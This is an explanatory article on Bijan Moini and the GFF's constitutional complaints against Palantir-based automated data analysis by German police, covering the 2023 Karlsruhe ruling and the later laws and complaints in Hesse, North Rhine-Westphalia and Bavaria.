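# Bijan Moini and the GFF against Palantir-based policing in Bavaria and the rest of Germany

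## Moini, the GFF and the 2023 ruling on police data analysis

German police forces keep their records in many separate databases. Over the past decade, several forces have bought software that merges these databases and searches them for connections. Lawyers usually call this automated data analysis, while critics call it data mining. Police in four of the sixteen federal states (Länder) now do it with the help of the US company Palantir, according to Kurz and Eickstädt's *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026), an interview on the news site netzpolitik.org. Each Land writes its own police law, so the limits on the software vary. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (Society for Civil Rights, GFF), a Berlin organisation founded in 2015, has challenged several of these laws before the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. It won the first ruling on 16 February 2023, and both sides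 have since used that judgment to support their arguments.

Bijan Moini, a lawyer born in 1984, has led the GFF's legal team since autumn 2021. The GFF's profile page, *Bijan Moini*, lists him as Legal Director, and the lobby register of the Bundestag (2026) still listed him as a GFF representative in March 2026. A 2022 festival biography, SILBERSALZ's *Dr. Bijan Moini*, already described him as head of legal, although Ulf Buermeyer, then the GFF's president, held the formal title of Legal Director until May 2023, according to his *CV*. Moini wrote his doctorate under Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, on whether the state may run an internet pillory for sex offenders. He has also written a novel about artificial intelligence, *The Cube* (2019), and a polemic on freedom in the digital age (2020).

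Moini's formal role in the 2023 case was small. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) lists two law professors as representatives, Tobias Singelnstein for all the complainants from Hesse and Sebastian Golla for all those from Hamburg. Moini also represented one of the six Hamburg complainants, and his GFF colleague Sarah Lincoln represented one of the five from Hesse.

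### How a test case reaches Karlsruhe

A constitutional complaint is an application to the Federal Constitutional Court by people who say that a law or an official act violates their fundamental rights. Anyone may file one, but the odds are poor. The court received 4,722 in 2025 and accepted only a small share for decision, as Kurz and Eickstädt note. (Kurz is no neutral observer here, having spoken for the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, at the hearing in the 2023 case.)

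In an interview, the GFF lawyer Franziska Görlitz describes the organisation's method as strategic litigation. The GFF picks a legal question it wants the courts to settle, finds people whose situation raises it, and runs the case as much for the precedent as for the client. It has conducted more than a hundred such proceedings, and 26 current ones concern state surveillance.

Ordinarily, a complainant must be subjected to a measure, sue over it and lose in the lower courts before the Federal Constitutional Court will hear the case. Görlitz explains why police data analysis is an exception. The police do it in secret, so the people affected may never find out, and the court does not expect them to wait until it happens. They can challenge the statute directly if they show that the measure is more likely than usual to affect them. That requirement probably explains some of the names on the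 Hesse complaint, which the GFF filed in 2019 with three other groups. The GFF's *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse* lists among the complainants the lawyer Seda Basay-Yildiz and the retired teacher Silvia Gingold, whom the domestic intelligence service has watched since her youth. The Hamburg complaint followed in November 2020, with journalists' and lawyers' associations among the partners, according to the GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*.

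### What the software does

Hesse bought Gotham, Palantir's analysis product, in 2017 and named its version Hessendata. The legislature supplied a specific legal basis only in 2018, after the police had started using the software. It acted because police records were held in unconnected systems, each with its own users and rules, and warning signs got lost between them. The explanatory memorandum to the bill cited the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, a case in which authorities had failed to share information.

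The evidence that Hesse's interior ministry gave the Federal Constitutional Court allows a fairly exact description of how the platform worked at the time.

1. It copied in the contents of three police databases automatically and refreshed them at regular intervals. One held law enforcement records, one held data kept for future investigations, and the third was the case management system, where officers write up more or less everything they deal with.
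2. Other sources joined these: connection data from telephone surveillance, lists of phones that had been in range of a given mast, the contents of seized mobiles, and the messages that police stations send one another. Officers could add material from other Länder, or from social networks with a court order, on request.
3. The software looked for links among persons, groups, organisations, objects and events across all of this. A shared address or football club can be enough for it to draw a line between two people, according to the GFF.
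4. An officer queried the result. Worldcrunch described a Hessian chief inspector opening the program to find a single search box, with which he could screen a suspect and the suspect's surroundings across sources that had long been incompatible.

At the time of the December 2022 hearing, 2,099 people had access to the platform, most of them criminal investigators with special training. They used it in around 14,000 cases a year.

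The problem starts with the case management system, which contains the names of drivers and witnesses from traffic accident reports, as well as people who once filed a complaint or gave the police a tip. The GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* uses as its standard example that witnessing an accident is enough to end up in the analysis. Hesse's ministry did not dispute that the data included such people. It told the judges that this data was extremely important, and that nobody who appeared in it was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because the police had documented something about them.

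A man under investigation for planning an attack might share an address with the witness to an old car accident. That match may be the detective's only visible lead to an accomplice, and police want the software because no one would find such a connection by leafing through files. But if the witness merely rented a flat in the same building, the software has drawn a bystander into the investigation without their knowledge. Excluding accident reports from the analysis would protect the bystander, but the police would also miss the accomplice. Hesse could point to serious uses of the software. Reuters reported that the state had used the analysis against the network accused of plotting to overthrow the federal government in December 2022 (More and Knapp (2023), in *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says*).

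At the hearing, the governments presented the data analysis as a more powerful form of ordinary police work, and Hesse's officials insisted that it involved no artificial intelligence. The GFF replied that pooling data on this scale was a new kind of intrusion and needed its own limits.

### The test

The judges accepted that preventing serious crime through data analysis is a legitimate aim, that the software serves this aim, and that no milder method would work equally well. But they held that the analysis interferes with the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose data it uses. This constitutional right lets people decide on the disclosure and use of their personal data.

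Part of the justification concerns where the data came from. If the police want to use information for a new purpose, the court asks whether they could lawfully have collected it for that purpose by comparably intrusive means. A stricter rule applies to data from bugged homes and remotely searched computers. The court developed these principles in earlier cases, when human officers did most of the comparing and could handle only a limited amount of data. Software removes that limit and can produce profiles of a person's movements, habits and relationships that no manual search would yield, so the analysis needs its own justification, beyond the one for collecting the data.

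The more serious the intrusion, the stronger the justification it needs and the more the police must show before they begin. Seriousness depends mainly on the type and amount of data and on the permitted method. The intrusion is more serious if the data includes uninvolved people, if the platform is connected to the internet, or if officers may search for statistical anomalies without starting from a known fact. It is more serious still if the program rates how dangerous an individual is. A legislature can make the intrusion less serious by allowing only police data, excluding biometrics, requiring officers to add files by hand for each case, or restricting access to a few qualified staff.

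| Intrusion | Danger required | Interests the police may protect |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Identifiable danger | Particularly weighty ones: life, limb, liberty, the existence or security of the state, vital infrastructure |
| Less serious, with a higher threshold | Identifiable danger | Interests of at least considerable weight |
| Less serious, with a lower threshold | Something short of an identifiable danger | Particularly weighty ones only |
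| No deeper than slow manual work, or aimed only at finding dangerous places | The rules on reusing data may be enough, though some grounds must exist | Whatever those rules allow |

The most important term is "identifiable danger" (*konkretisierte Gefahr*). The police must have specific facts, not just general experience, showing at least what type of incident may occur and that it will occur within a foreseeable time. They do not have to know exactly how the harm will come about. The facts must also point to particular people, known well enough for the police to aim the measure at them and largely confine it to them.

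A legislature can therefore let its police start an analysis earlier if it narrows their powers in the statute itself. The statute must specify which databases may be included, explicitly rule out self-learning systems, and set basic limits on how far the process runs automatically. Police authorities may fill in technical details, provided that they publish them. The court requires publication for much the same reason that it lets people sue early. Those affected seldom learn of an analysis and so seldom challenge one, which gives the administrative courts little chance to correct a vague rule through individual cases.

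### Hamburg's law and Hesse's

Neither statute came close to meeting this standard. Both allowed the police to analyse data as a precaution against serious crimes in "justified individual cases", and the Federal Constitutional Court found that they placed almost no limits on the data or methods used. As worded, they would have permitted comprehensive profiles of people and their circles "with a single click".

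Hesse's best defence was that its police did not use the power as broadly as the statute allowed. It said officers ran an analysis only if someone had already committed a listed offence, or facts suggested this, and if similar offences were likely to follow. The judges took this argument seriously but found weaknesses in it. For some types of crime, the police assumed that more offences were always imminent. They treated all data on the platform as suitable for every case. They also did not label data by origin, so it was hard to see how they could exclude material from wiretaps. The more basic problem was that the statute did not require any of the restraint Hesse described. The court assesses a power by what the law makes possible, so neither police practice nor the current limits of the technology could make the statute constitutional.

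Hamburg's provision was void at once, which had little effect on the police there, since they had never used it. Hesse's stayed in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest, because its police used it regularly and had not used it to its full extent. In the meantime, they could run an analysis only if specific facts led them to suspect that someone had committed a particularly serious offence, and if they expected similar offences that would endanger lives or the security of the state. An officer had to justify each analysis in writing, and the police could not include data from telephone surveillance, undercover investigators and similar sources.

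The court ruled only on data analysis used as a precaution against crime, but this covered about 12,000 of the 14,000 yearly cases in Hesse. In the other 2,000, police used analysis to avert a danger to certain legal interests, and they could continue to do so. The complainants had also challenged that power and raised objections about transparency and oversight, but they had not argued these points well enough for the court to consider them. Hesse and Hamburg each had to pay two-thirds of the complainants' costs.

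The judges expressly left open whether a legislature that requires an identifiable danger must still restrict the data and methods by statute. A government could conclude that it may keep a very large pool of data as long as the threshold for using it is high.

### First reactions

The GFF said that its complaint had "significantly reduced the risk of innocent citizens being targeted by the police". In Hamburg this can only refer to a future risk, while in Hesse any reduction depended on the replacement law, which the GFF then challenged in 2024. Klaus Landefeld, a complainant and board member of the internet industry association eco, said in eco's *Police Software in Hessen and Hamburg* (2023) that the decision showed how problematic state laws become when they keep expanding powers.

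The ruling also gave supporters of the software reasons to be satisfied. The court's president, Stephan Harbarth, pointed out that the Länder could still create a constitutional legal basis for such analysis. The detectives' union BDK took the judgment as confirmation that the police may use automated analysis to prevent serious crime, and called on Länder other than Hesse and Hamburg to act.

According to More and Knapp, Jan Hiesserich, Palantir's strategy chief in Europe, responded in the newspaper Handelsblatt that the company supplies software, not data, and that customers alone decide, within the law, which data is relevant. His reply reasonably addresses the first half of the court's test, the type and amount of data. It is weaker on the second half, the method of analysis, because a police force can only choose among the functions that Palantir has built.

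## North Rhine-Westphalia and Hesse: the complaints of 2022 and 2024

A third complaint about the same software had been pending at the Federal Constitutional Court for four months when the court announced its 2023 ruling. It came from North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, where the police call their Gotham platform DAR (*Datenbankübergreifende Analyse und Recherche*, cross-database analysis and research). Moini signed the complaint (1 BvR 1908/22) on 5 October 2022 as the only representative of all six complainants, and Simone Ruf coordinated the case at the GFF. In the GFF's *NRW Police Act*, Ruf calls automated analysis by the police "a black hole in terms of fundamental rights".

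### The complaint against section 23(6)

The complainants had to show that the police were more likely than usual to analyse their data. In *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, the text of the complaint, Moini (2022) names two of them. Jasper Prigge is a Düsseldorf lawyer who has acted for people around Fridays for Future and antifascist groups, and who files requests for clients who think they are in a police database. Sebastian Weiermann reports on social movements for the newspaper nd, and the police have summoned him as a suspect over his coverage of protests. The software could pick up either man's data even if he were not a suspect. Prigge speaks at demonstrations, and Moini argued that he could have met an offender there without knowing it and ended up in police files as a result.

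The Landtag (state parliament) had added the disputed provision, section 23(6) of the police act, in April 2022. Its first sentence let the police merge all the personal data they had lawfully stored, with no further condition. They could then analyse the merged data, together with other lawfully collected data, to prevent certain sexual offences and the offences for which German investigators may tap a phone. They could also do so to avert a danger to the state, to life, limb or liberty, or to valuable property that the public has an interest in preserving.

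DAR drew on the national police information system INPOL and on the state's own case and investigation systems. It could also query the population register and the federal vehicle register, and officers could add material from social media. So a search could turn up residents who had never dealt with the police, because they owned a car or were registered at an address.

North Rhine-Westphalia could answer the charge of data mining with section 23(6), which prohibited analysing the merged data for connections "independently", whether by statistical methods or in any other way. The ban did not limit how much data could be merged, but an officer had to put a question to the system, and the police had to log it. The government's explanatory memorandum accordingly described the provision as a clarification of what the police could already do. Moini replied that this description disguised an intrusive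 new measure, and cited the state's data protection commissioner, who took the same view. The memorandum partly supports him, since it also says that the analysis should establish "relationships or connections" between people, groups, institutions and objects.

Moini could not yet cite the 2023 ruling. He relied on a decision of 2020, in which the court had struck down part of the law on the anti-terror database, a file that police and intelligence agencies share. That law had allowed them to mine the file for new connections. Moini argued that DAR was about as intrusive and had to meet the same conditions, and that section 23(6) failed them in several ways:

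- **The police could start too early.** The list of offences included some that require neither harm nor a concrete danger, such as preparing a serious act of violence or forming a criminal organisation. The GFF also objected to the inclusion of bribery of public officials.
- **The list was in federal law.** If the Bundestag added an offence to it, the powers of the state's police grew without a vote in the Landtag.
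- **People could hardly defend themselves.** The police did not have to tell them about an analysis, their right to ask was weak, and the rules on oversight, deletion and data quality were thin.

Moini also warned that the analysis would entrench human prejudice in the records, and that more people would risk "ending up in the crosshairs of the police" without having given any cause.

The 2023 ruling considerably strengthened the first of these points. The Hesse provision that the court rejected used the same list of wiretap offences and also allowed analysis as a precaution. The government in Düsseldorf nevertheless read the judgment as confirmation that it could use the software to avert dangers. That reading is generous, since the judges had not examined Hesse's equivalent power.

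### The rewrite of 2025

The Landtag did not amend section 23(6) until November 2025. The amending act, GV. NRW.'s *Achtes Gesetz zur Änderung des Polizeigesetzes des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen* (2025), is dated 2 December.

Marius Kühne and Andreas Kanakakis describe the new rules on analysis in *Patchwork Policing* (2025), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog. The police may include material from bugged homes and remotely searched computers only if it is essential to avert a present danger to someone's life, limb or liberty. The act sets no limits on other data. Contrary to what one might expect after the 2023 ruling, the Landtag also dropped the old ban on self-learning systems, so the police may now use them.

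The act also changed how the police law grades crimes. An offence is now "of considerable significance" if the maximum sentence is more than three years, and "particularly serious" if it is more than five. Simple theft, with a maximum of five years, falls into the first group. A new section 24b lets the police reuse data to develop IT.

Kühne and Kanakakis conclude that the Landtag has given the police "carte blanche" and unconstitutionally left the essential rules to internal guidelines. Their case is strongest where the police act before there is an identifiable danger. It is weaker once such a danger exists, because the 2023 ruling left open whether the statute must then limit data and methods at all.

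The state's data protection commissioner, Bettina Gayk, also objects. According to netzpolitik.org's summary of its 2026 article, on the topic page *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*, Gayk doubts in her activity report for 2025 (the LDI NRW's *31. Bericht*) that the provision is lawful. The article's headline is stronger, "Palantir-Gesetz nicht verfassungskonform" (Palantir law not constitutional), but it reports Gayk's view, not a court's. A commissioner can criticise a statute and inspect how the police use it, but only the constitutional courts can strike it down.

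Some of Gayk's reasons appear in heise online's *NRW Data Protection Officer warns against data usage at any cost*. Authorities may train AI on personal data if anonymising it would take a lot of effort. Large data collections are almost never up to date, and in the worst case an error in them could lead to the prosecution of an innocent person. Gayk also fears that US law could give American authorities access to the police data that Palantir's software handles. In the heise online interview *AI training for police & Co*, Gayk speaks of excessive surveillance.

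### The refusal of February 2026

In February 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear Moini's complaint. Görlitz, the GFF lawyer, explained in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* that the change in the law had made the case moot. This makes sense procedurally, because Moini was challenging a version of the law that no longer applied, and the police could no longer use the power against anyone.

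Three judges can refuse to hear a case if they agree. They need not give reasons, and there is no appeal. The refusal was not a ruling on the merits, so it did not settle whether the old or new version of section 23(6) was constitutional. The GFF notes that the police may still use Gotham under the amended law.

This is a rather unhappy result for the GFF. The police worked for more than three years with a provision much like the one the court had rejected in Hesse. The Landtag then replaced it with one that allows more, at least in terms of methods, and the replacement ended the lawsuit. A new complaint directly against the statute must reach the court within a year of the law's entry into force, so by around the end of 2026. The GFF's overview of its cases lists pending complaints against the laws of Hesse and Bavaria, but none against the new section 23(6). After the deadline, any challenge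 would have to go through the lower courts, which is hard to do when the measure is secret.

North Rhine-Westphalia has decided to replace Palantir. According to an amendment tabled within Grüne NRW, the state branch of the Greens, the five-year contract for DAR was due to end in October 2026. In November the interior ministry announced that the Munich company Celonis had won the Europe-wide tender with its product Lens. The ministry said that Lens would cost less than Palantir's software and strengthen the state's digital sovereignty, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reported. The interior minister, Herbert Reul of the Christian Democrats, said he had always made clear that he would not take this technology away from investigators, who needed it to prevent serious crimes. *Polizei NRW vergibt Datenanalyse-Software an Celonis* (Olav, 2026) adds that "DAR II" will run on the police's own IT and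 that the timetable is still open. *Polizeisoftware in NRW* (Schmalenberg) reports that Palantir criticised the new software and that the parties in the Landtag countered the criticism.

The switch may address Gayk's worry about American access, but not the other objections, because section 23(6) applies to whatever software the police buy. This point is missing from much of the political argument. The state's Greens, who govern with Reul's party, voted unanimously against Palantir in 2026, but netzpolitik.org observed that they still liked automated analysis itself.

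### Hesse's second law

Hesse had to act faster, since its old provision would lapse at the end of September 2023. The new section 25a of its police act came into force on 12 July, with the declared aim of keeping Hessendata running. The GFF filed its second Hesse complaint on 21 June 2024 (1 BvR 1557/24). Tobias Singelnstein, the Frankfurt law professor who had represented the Hesse complainants in the first case, wrote the new complaint, and Moini did not run it. The six new complainants include activists and people from the organised fan scene who have often come into contact with the police.

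The complaint, Singelnstein (2024), in *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, sets out what the Landtag in Wiesbaden changed:

| | Law of 2018 | Law of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When the police may analyse | As a precaution against serious crime, or in a concrete danger | The same two cases, plus an identifiable danger |
| Databases | No list | A list, though each entry can cover several kinds of data |
| Bugged homes and searched computers | Not excluded | Excluded |
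| Telephone connection data | Not excluded | Excluded for one of the three grounds |
| Case files on "uninvolved" people | Included | Excluded, according to the wording |
| Internet | No explicit ban on a connection | No connection, but officers may add online data by hand |

On paper, Hesse did a good deal more than North Rhine-Westphalia. It took its definition of an identifiable danger almost word for word from the court, and several of the exclusions follow suggestions in the judgment. The law also requires officers to give reasons for an analysis and allows the police's own data protection officer to carry out spot checks.

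Singelnstein replies that the changes amount to a "wordy sham restriction", a phrase he takes from a legal commentary by Michael Bäuerle. His main objection is that Hesse made very free use of the court's permission to leave technical details to administrative rules. These rules specify which officers may see which data, how the police sort and label it, and what an officer has to write when justifying an analysis. He argues that these matters determine how deep the intrusion goes, so the Landtag has to decide them itself.

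The GFF had always asked for protection for people such as the witness to a traffic accident. The exclusion of uninvolved people appears to offer this, but it works only if someone separates witnesses from suspects, and the administration sets the rules for doing so. If the police still take the view that Hesse's ministry took in the first case, that nobody in the files is "uninvolved", the exclusion could protect very few people.

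Methods are the other weak spot. According to Singelnstein, the new statute still does not rule out artificial intelligence, and he finds no safeguards against discrimination. The Chaos Computer Club made a similar point in a statement to the court in March 2026. The rules are as open about methods as one could imagine, the CCC wrote, and look tailored to a supplier that treats the inner workings of its system as a trade secret. (The club is an ally of the GFF and supports its Bavarian complaint.)

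Hesse can argue that a statute full of technical detail would soon be out of date, and that the court allowed it to leave details to administrative rules. The dispute is then about how much a legislature may leave to such rules, which the 2023 ruling did not define precisely. Singelnstein asks the court to clarify this, with other Länder that are planning similar laws in mind.

The case was still pending in early December 2026. The court has served the complaint on the other parties so that they can respond. It can skip this step for complaints it refuses to hear, so the case has already got further than most.

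### How other legislatures answered the ruling

*Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, September 2026) places the ruling in a long series of almost three dozen decisions on the security authorities' information powers. In those earlier cases, too, the court left the power itself in place but required the legislature to fix the details. This time, the legislative changes extended well beyond the two Länder that had lost. Bäuerle describes a wave of federal and state bills with widely varying rules, and says two of the new laws are already being challenged. He made the "sham restriction" remark, so he is hardly a neutral judge of Hesse's new law.

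Baden-Württemberg, which amended its police law in the same month as North Rhine-Westphalia, shows most clearly how far the answers diverge. As Kühne and Kanakakis explain, its statute sorts data into tiers. It excludes material from bugged homes and searched computers. It routinely includes case files and police information systems, which contain notes on witnesses. Officers may add telephone connection data, evidence or internet data where a particular case requires it. They may use the contents of tapped calls and lists of the phones near a given mast only if there is a concrete or identifiable danger. This looks much more like the graduated scheme the court had sketched, although it still includes data on people who merely witnessed an accident.

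Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures make so little use of the court's guidance. They point out that the choice of databases is a particularly direct way to reduce the intrusion. A likely reason is that most of the bystanders are in the case files, which detectives would not want to lose.

Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, raises a more radical objection. He argues that merging the records of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into one permanent pool is already a serious intrusion, even if no officer ever searches it. The laws set no time limit for keeping data in the pool and no threshold for putting it there, and Botta considers them unconstitutional for that reason alone. If he is right, a high threshold for the analysis would not make them constitutional. The pending Hesse case may not settle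 the question, because Singelnstein's list of challenged provisions covers the analysis but omits the sentence that permits the merging.

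## Bavaria: the VeRA system and the complaint of July 2025

Unlike Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia, Bavaria drafted its first law on automated data analysis after the 2023 ruling. It had already signed a framework contract with Palantir in March 2022 for a version of Gotham called VeRA (*Verfahrensübergreifende Recherche- und Analyseplattform*, cross-procedural research and analysis platform). Other governments in Germany can also use the contract. The research organisation Fraunhofer reviewed the source code, and the police ran tests before September 2024. A pilot phase lasted until December 2024, and VeRA has been in regular use since.

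On the day of the 2023 ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised to take it fully into account and to give VeRA a legal basis in the state's Police Tasks Act, according to Euro Security's *Interior Minister Joachim Herrmann announces*. He named no date for introducing the system. The new provision, Article 61a, took effect on 1 August 2024.

The GFF's *Black box Palantir* alleges that the police had used the software for at least a year before that without any legal basis, and that Bavaria legislated only after data protection officers complained. That year must fall during the test runs, because the pilot came after Article 61a. Mark Zöller (2024), a Munich law professor who advised the Landtag on the bill, gives the GFF some support by describing the bill as the first authorisation for searches across the police's databases. Whether the tests were unlawful depends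 largely on whether they used real people's records, since invented data would not have required a legal basis. The claim about the state's motive is less convincing, since Herrmann had announced a statute almost eighteen months before it took effect. The Federal Constitutional Court need not decide any of this, because the GFF's complaint challenges only the statute.

### What Article 61a permits

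The provision has three grounds for analysis, each with its own conditions. The labels in the table are informal.

| Ground | When the police may analyse | What they may protect | Which data they may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ground (paragraph 1) | A danger, or at least an impending danger | A list of important interests | All the police's own automated systems, plus other lawfully collected data; material from bugged homes only if the danger is urgent |
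| Series ground (paragraph 2, no. 1) | Facts suggest that further similar offences will follow within a foreseeable time | Whatever is protected by the offences for which investigators may secretly search a computer | Listed police databases; nothing from bugged homes or remotely searched computers, no audio or video, no biometric data of certain kinds |
| Property ground (paragraph 2, no. 2) | A danger or an impending danger | A longer list of interests, which extends to property | The same as for the series ground |

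(The complaint's opening summary attaches impending danger to the series ground instead of the property ground. This is evidently a slip, because the detailed description a few pages later matches the table.)

Some safeguards apply throughout. Only trained staff may use the software, they may see only the data they need, and the program may display only results that match their search. Staff must record why the conditions for an analysis were met, and the police must log each step. Only officers specified in the act may order an analysis on the series or property grounds.

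Article 61a also bans the police from using self-learning systems, letting the software alone make a decision that harms someone, or matching their data directly and automatically with open networks such as the internet. The government's explanatory memorandum confirms that officers can still add material from social media by hand.

### The complaint

Moini signed the complaint on 22 July 2025, nine days before the one-year deadline, as the only representative of the eight complainants. They include a criminal defence lawyer, activists and members of a support group for fans of the football club SpVgg Fürth. One of them, the musician Johannes König, helped organise the protests against earlier changes to the police act. The Chaos Computer Club supports the case. Its spokesperson Constanze Kurz mainly objects that the police will depend for years on deliberately opaque software. Görlitz, who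 presented the case for the GFF, said that "Bavaria is not Gotham City" and that opaque algorithms must not take control of investigations.

To show that the law affects these eight people, Moini points out that some of their data is demonstrably in police databases. The police usually have to review stored data on adults only after ten years, and a review need not lead to deletion. They also do not have to tell anyone about an analysis. The government reasons that people receive any notice they are due when the police first collect the data.

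Another gap affects the defence lawyer. Bavarian law restricts the collection and use of confidential communications with lawyers and journalists, but the relevant article does not mention data analysis. Even if it applied, it might not help, because a suspect's phone may contain a lawyer's number without any sign that the contact was professional.

### Almost unlimited data

Most of the data that worries the GFF is in the police case management system, IGVP. On 30 August 2022 it held 38,659,637 entries for people in 21,849,507 cases. Bavaria has about 13 million inhabitants, so many people must appear more than once. Most of the entries concerned witnesses, injured parties and people who had given information, not suspects. These figures come from Thomas Petri, the state's data protection commissioner. Moini cites his statement to the Landtag.

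Under the main ground, the police may also use the contents of tapped calls, reports from undercover officers, number plate scans and data on which phones were near a mast. A single mast query can return about 100,000 records. The police can also import data from other forces by hand, and the statute does not specify whether this data must be deleted after the investigation ends.

None of this makes the main ground unconstitutional by itself. According to Moini, the government already concedes in the explanatory memorandum that analysis on this ground is a serious intrusion, which is what much of his long account of the data sets out to prove. A statute that requires an identifiable danger may not have to limit the data at all, so the breadth of the data matters most if Bavaria's threshold is lower than that.

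It matters differently for the series and property grounds, where the government can point to real restrictions, most of them suggested by the court, and argue that they make the intrusion less serious. Moini's best answer is that case management data remains available on all three grounds. Hesse's new law at least excludes uninvolved people on paper, but Bavaria's does not, nor does it require the police to mark their records.

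A wider problem is the lack of labels showing where data came from, which the court had already criticised in Hesse. Bavaria's police act requires labels for especially sensitive data, but Article 61a does not refer to this duty, and the legislature has suspended it until 25 May 2028. This is one of the complaint's most concrete points, and the government will find it hard to answer.

Hesse left many details to administrative rules, but Article 61a does not authorise any such rules. Moini therefore argues that the statute itself has to settle the technical and organisational details. For example, the article limits data access to what is "necessary" without giving criteria. Requests to the interior ministry and the state criminal police office in May 2025 did not even establish whether internal rules existed.

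The complaint may also raise Botta's question of whether the police are allowed to merge their data into a permanent pool at all. In Bavaria, the same sentence of the law permits both the merging and the analysis, and Moini challenges both. He calls the merging an intrusion in its own right and objects that the wording does not clearly prohibit the police from keeping a permanent pool without any specific cause.

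### Methods left open

The government describes VeRA as a tool for searching data that the police already have, and says the limit on displayed results ensures that it remains one. It also argues that the ban on self-learning systems and the requirement for human control make a chance match much less likely to lead to police action against someone.

Moini replies that the wording allows far more than a search:

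- The purpose of the power is "to gain new insights", and another article already covers simple data matching.
- A ban on self-learning systems would make little sense if the software could only look things up.
- An officer may search for statistical anomalies, and can then base any number of further searches on the results.

He also cites a Palantir promotional video in which Gotham predicts the routes of ships during an attack. A video for military customers is weak evidence of what officers in Munich can do with VeRA. But in the Hesse case the court considered what the law made possible, so the government will have to defend the wording of the Bavarian law as well as VeRA's current configuration.

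The ban on self-learning systems is Bavaria's strongest argument, because the 2023 ruling calls for such a ban if the threshold is low. Moini argues that the ban does not exclude artificial intelligence clearly or completely, and that complex algorithms could still produce results nobody can retrace. He expects this to happen because Gotham has AI functions. A model that the manufacturer trained in advance and that no longer changes in use would be a borderline case. If the judges read the ban as covering such models, this part of the complaint becomes much weaker.

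The ban on automated decisions is weaker. It refers to an EU directive on data protection in policing, which prohibits adverse decisions based solely on automated processing. Moini contends that even slight human involvement could therefore make a decision lawful. For example, the software might rate how dangerous someone is, and an officer might then order surveillance largely because of that rating.

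He has to address a December 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU that supports the opposite view. In a case about Schufa, a German credit agency, the court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Moini doubts that this helps people whom the police analyse. The judgment concerned a different law, and it would be hard to prove that a rating determined what officers did, because they have discretion and consider other information. They might still trust the rating too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

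The complainants' lawyer is arguing that a rule meant to protect them gives them very little protection. The court could interpret the rule to give more protection, which would leave the law in place but still benefit the complainants. On personal risk ratings, however, the 2023 ruling clearly supports Moini. Under that ruling, such ratings make an intrusion more serious, and Article 61a does not expressly prohibit them.

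### Impending danger

Traditionally, German police may act once a danger is concrete, meaning harm is about to occur. Bavaria lowered this threshold to an impending danger for some measures in 2017 and extended the change in 2018 (Rath 2026, *Ausweitung der Polizeibefugnisse*). Police can infer such a danger from a person's individual conduct or from preparatory acts by anyone. According to the Bavarian Constitutional Court (Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof), the Landtag revised the rule in 2021 and moved it to a separate article, 11a.

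The main ground and the property ground both rely on this definition. For serious data analysis, the 2023 ruling requires an identifiable danger involving particular people. The variant based on preparatory acts looks hard to reconcile with this because, as Moini reads it, the police may start an analysis when they have signs that someone is preparing a crime, even if they do not know who is involved. Detectives might reply that they have the software to find out who is involved, which is a sensible practical argument but does not meet the court's requirement.

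The other variant starts with a known person, so the conflict is less obvious. Moini objects that it makes individual conduct a general threshold for police action, which he says the constitution does not allow.

Herrmann answers by citing a judgment of 13 March 2025, the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Verfassungsmäßigkeit der Eingriffsbefugnis in Art. 11a PAG* (2025). The court largely rejected four challenges to the police act, held that Article 11a was compatible with the state's constitution, and gave guidance on how to interpret it. In the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Herrmann* (2025), the minister said that the judges had rejected the criticism and established the concept of impending danger in Bavarian police law.

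Moini maintains that the decision does not make the threshold constitutional. The court in Munich applied the Bavarian constitution, while the court in Karlsruhe will apply the Basic Law, the federal constitution. The Munich court also examined Article 11a as a general power, and a threshold that is high enough for ordinary police measures may still be too low for searching millions of records.

The government's better argument is the guidance, because Bavaria can cite a constitutional court's interpretation of the disputed words, whereas Hesse could only promise that its police used their power sparingly. Moini argues that no interpretation can make Article 11a constitutional, alone or in combination with Article 61a. If the federal judges disagree, they could uphold the law on the condition that the police apply it narrowly.

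### A witness and a series of burglaries

An invented case illustrates the dispute over property. A woman in Fürth calls the police to report a van she saw outside a workshop on the night of a burglary. An officer enters her name, address and phone number in IGVP. A year later she reports a second van near another workshop. The police then expect a series of burglaries and start an analysis on the property ground.

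Her entries are in the pool, because the listed databases include the case management system. The exclusions for this ground do not cover her data, which did not come from a bugged home or a searched computer. If an officer searches VeRA for everyone who appears in more than one of the burglary files, the program may display her name. The ban on automated decisions does not apply, because the officer decides what to do next. The officer may recognise her as a helpful neighbour and move on, or may look into her life more closely in case she was the burglars' lookout, and she will probably never find out either way.

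Burglary victims would have good reason to want this search. But under the 2023 test, the workshop owners' property is not weighty enough to justify a serious intrusion. It can justify at most a less serious one, and only where there is an identifiable danger.

Using VeRA to protect ordinary property is therefore lawful only if the restrictions make the intrusion less serious and an impending danger amounts to an identifiable one. Otherwise, the state would have to show that the analysis goes no deeper than slow manual work, which is difficult to argue for a system it bought to gain new insights. The permission to use VeRA for this purpose is probably the part of Article 61a most likely to fail.

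The series ground has a stronger precedent because it resembles the interim rule that the court gave Hesse in 2023, but that rule covered only offences that would endanger lives or the security of the state. Moini objects that Bavaria's list includes property crimes and acts that are punishable before any harm occurs. He also objects, as he did in North Rhine-Westphalia, that the list is in federal law.

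### Control and errors

Finally, Moini criticises the lack of regular outside checks while the system is running. He finds no adequate rules against software errors or discriminatory results, and too little protection against misuse or leaks connected with a private supplier.

The 2023 ruling offers him less support on this point. The court recognised that a method is more intrusive if it is prone to error or discrimination, but it did not examine the earlier complainants' objections about oversight. Moini devotes a separate part of the new complaint to the subject. The GFF's public claim that the algorithms "often have discriminatory effects" is stronger than its legal argument requires. The GFF only has to show that the legislature failed to take precautions against discrimination, even if it cannot prove that VeRA discriminates.

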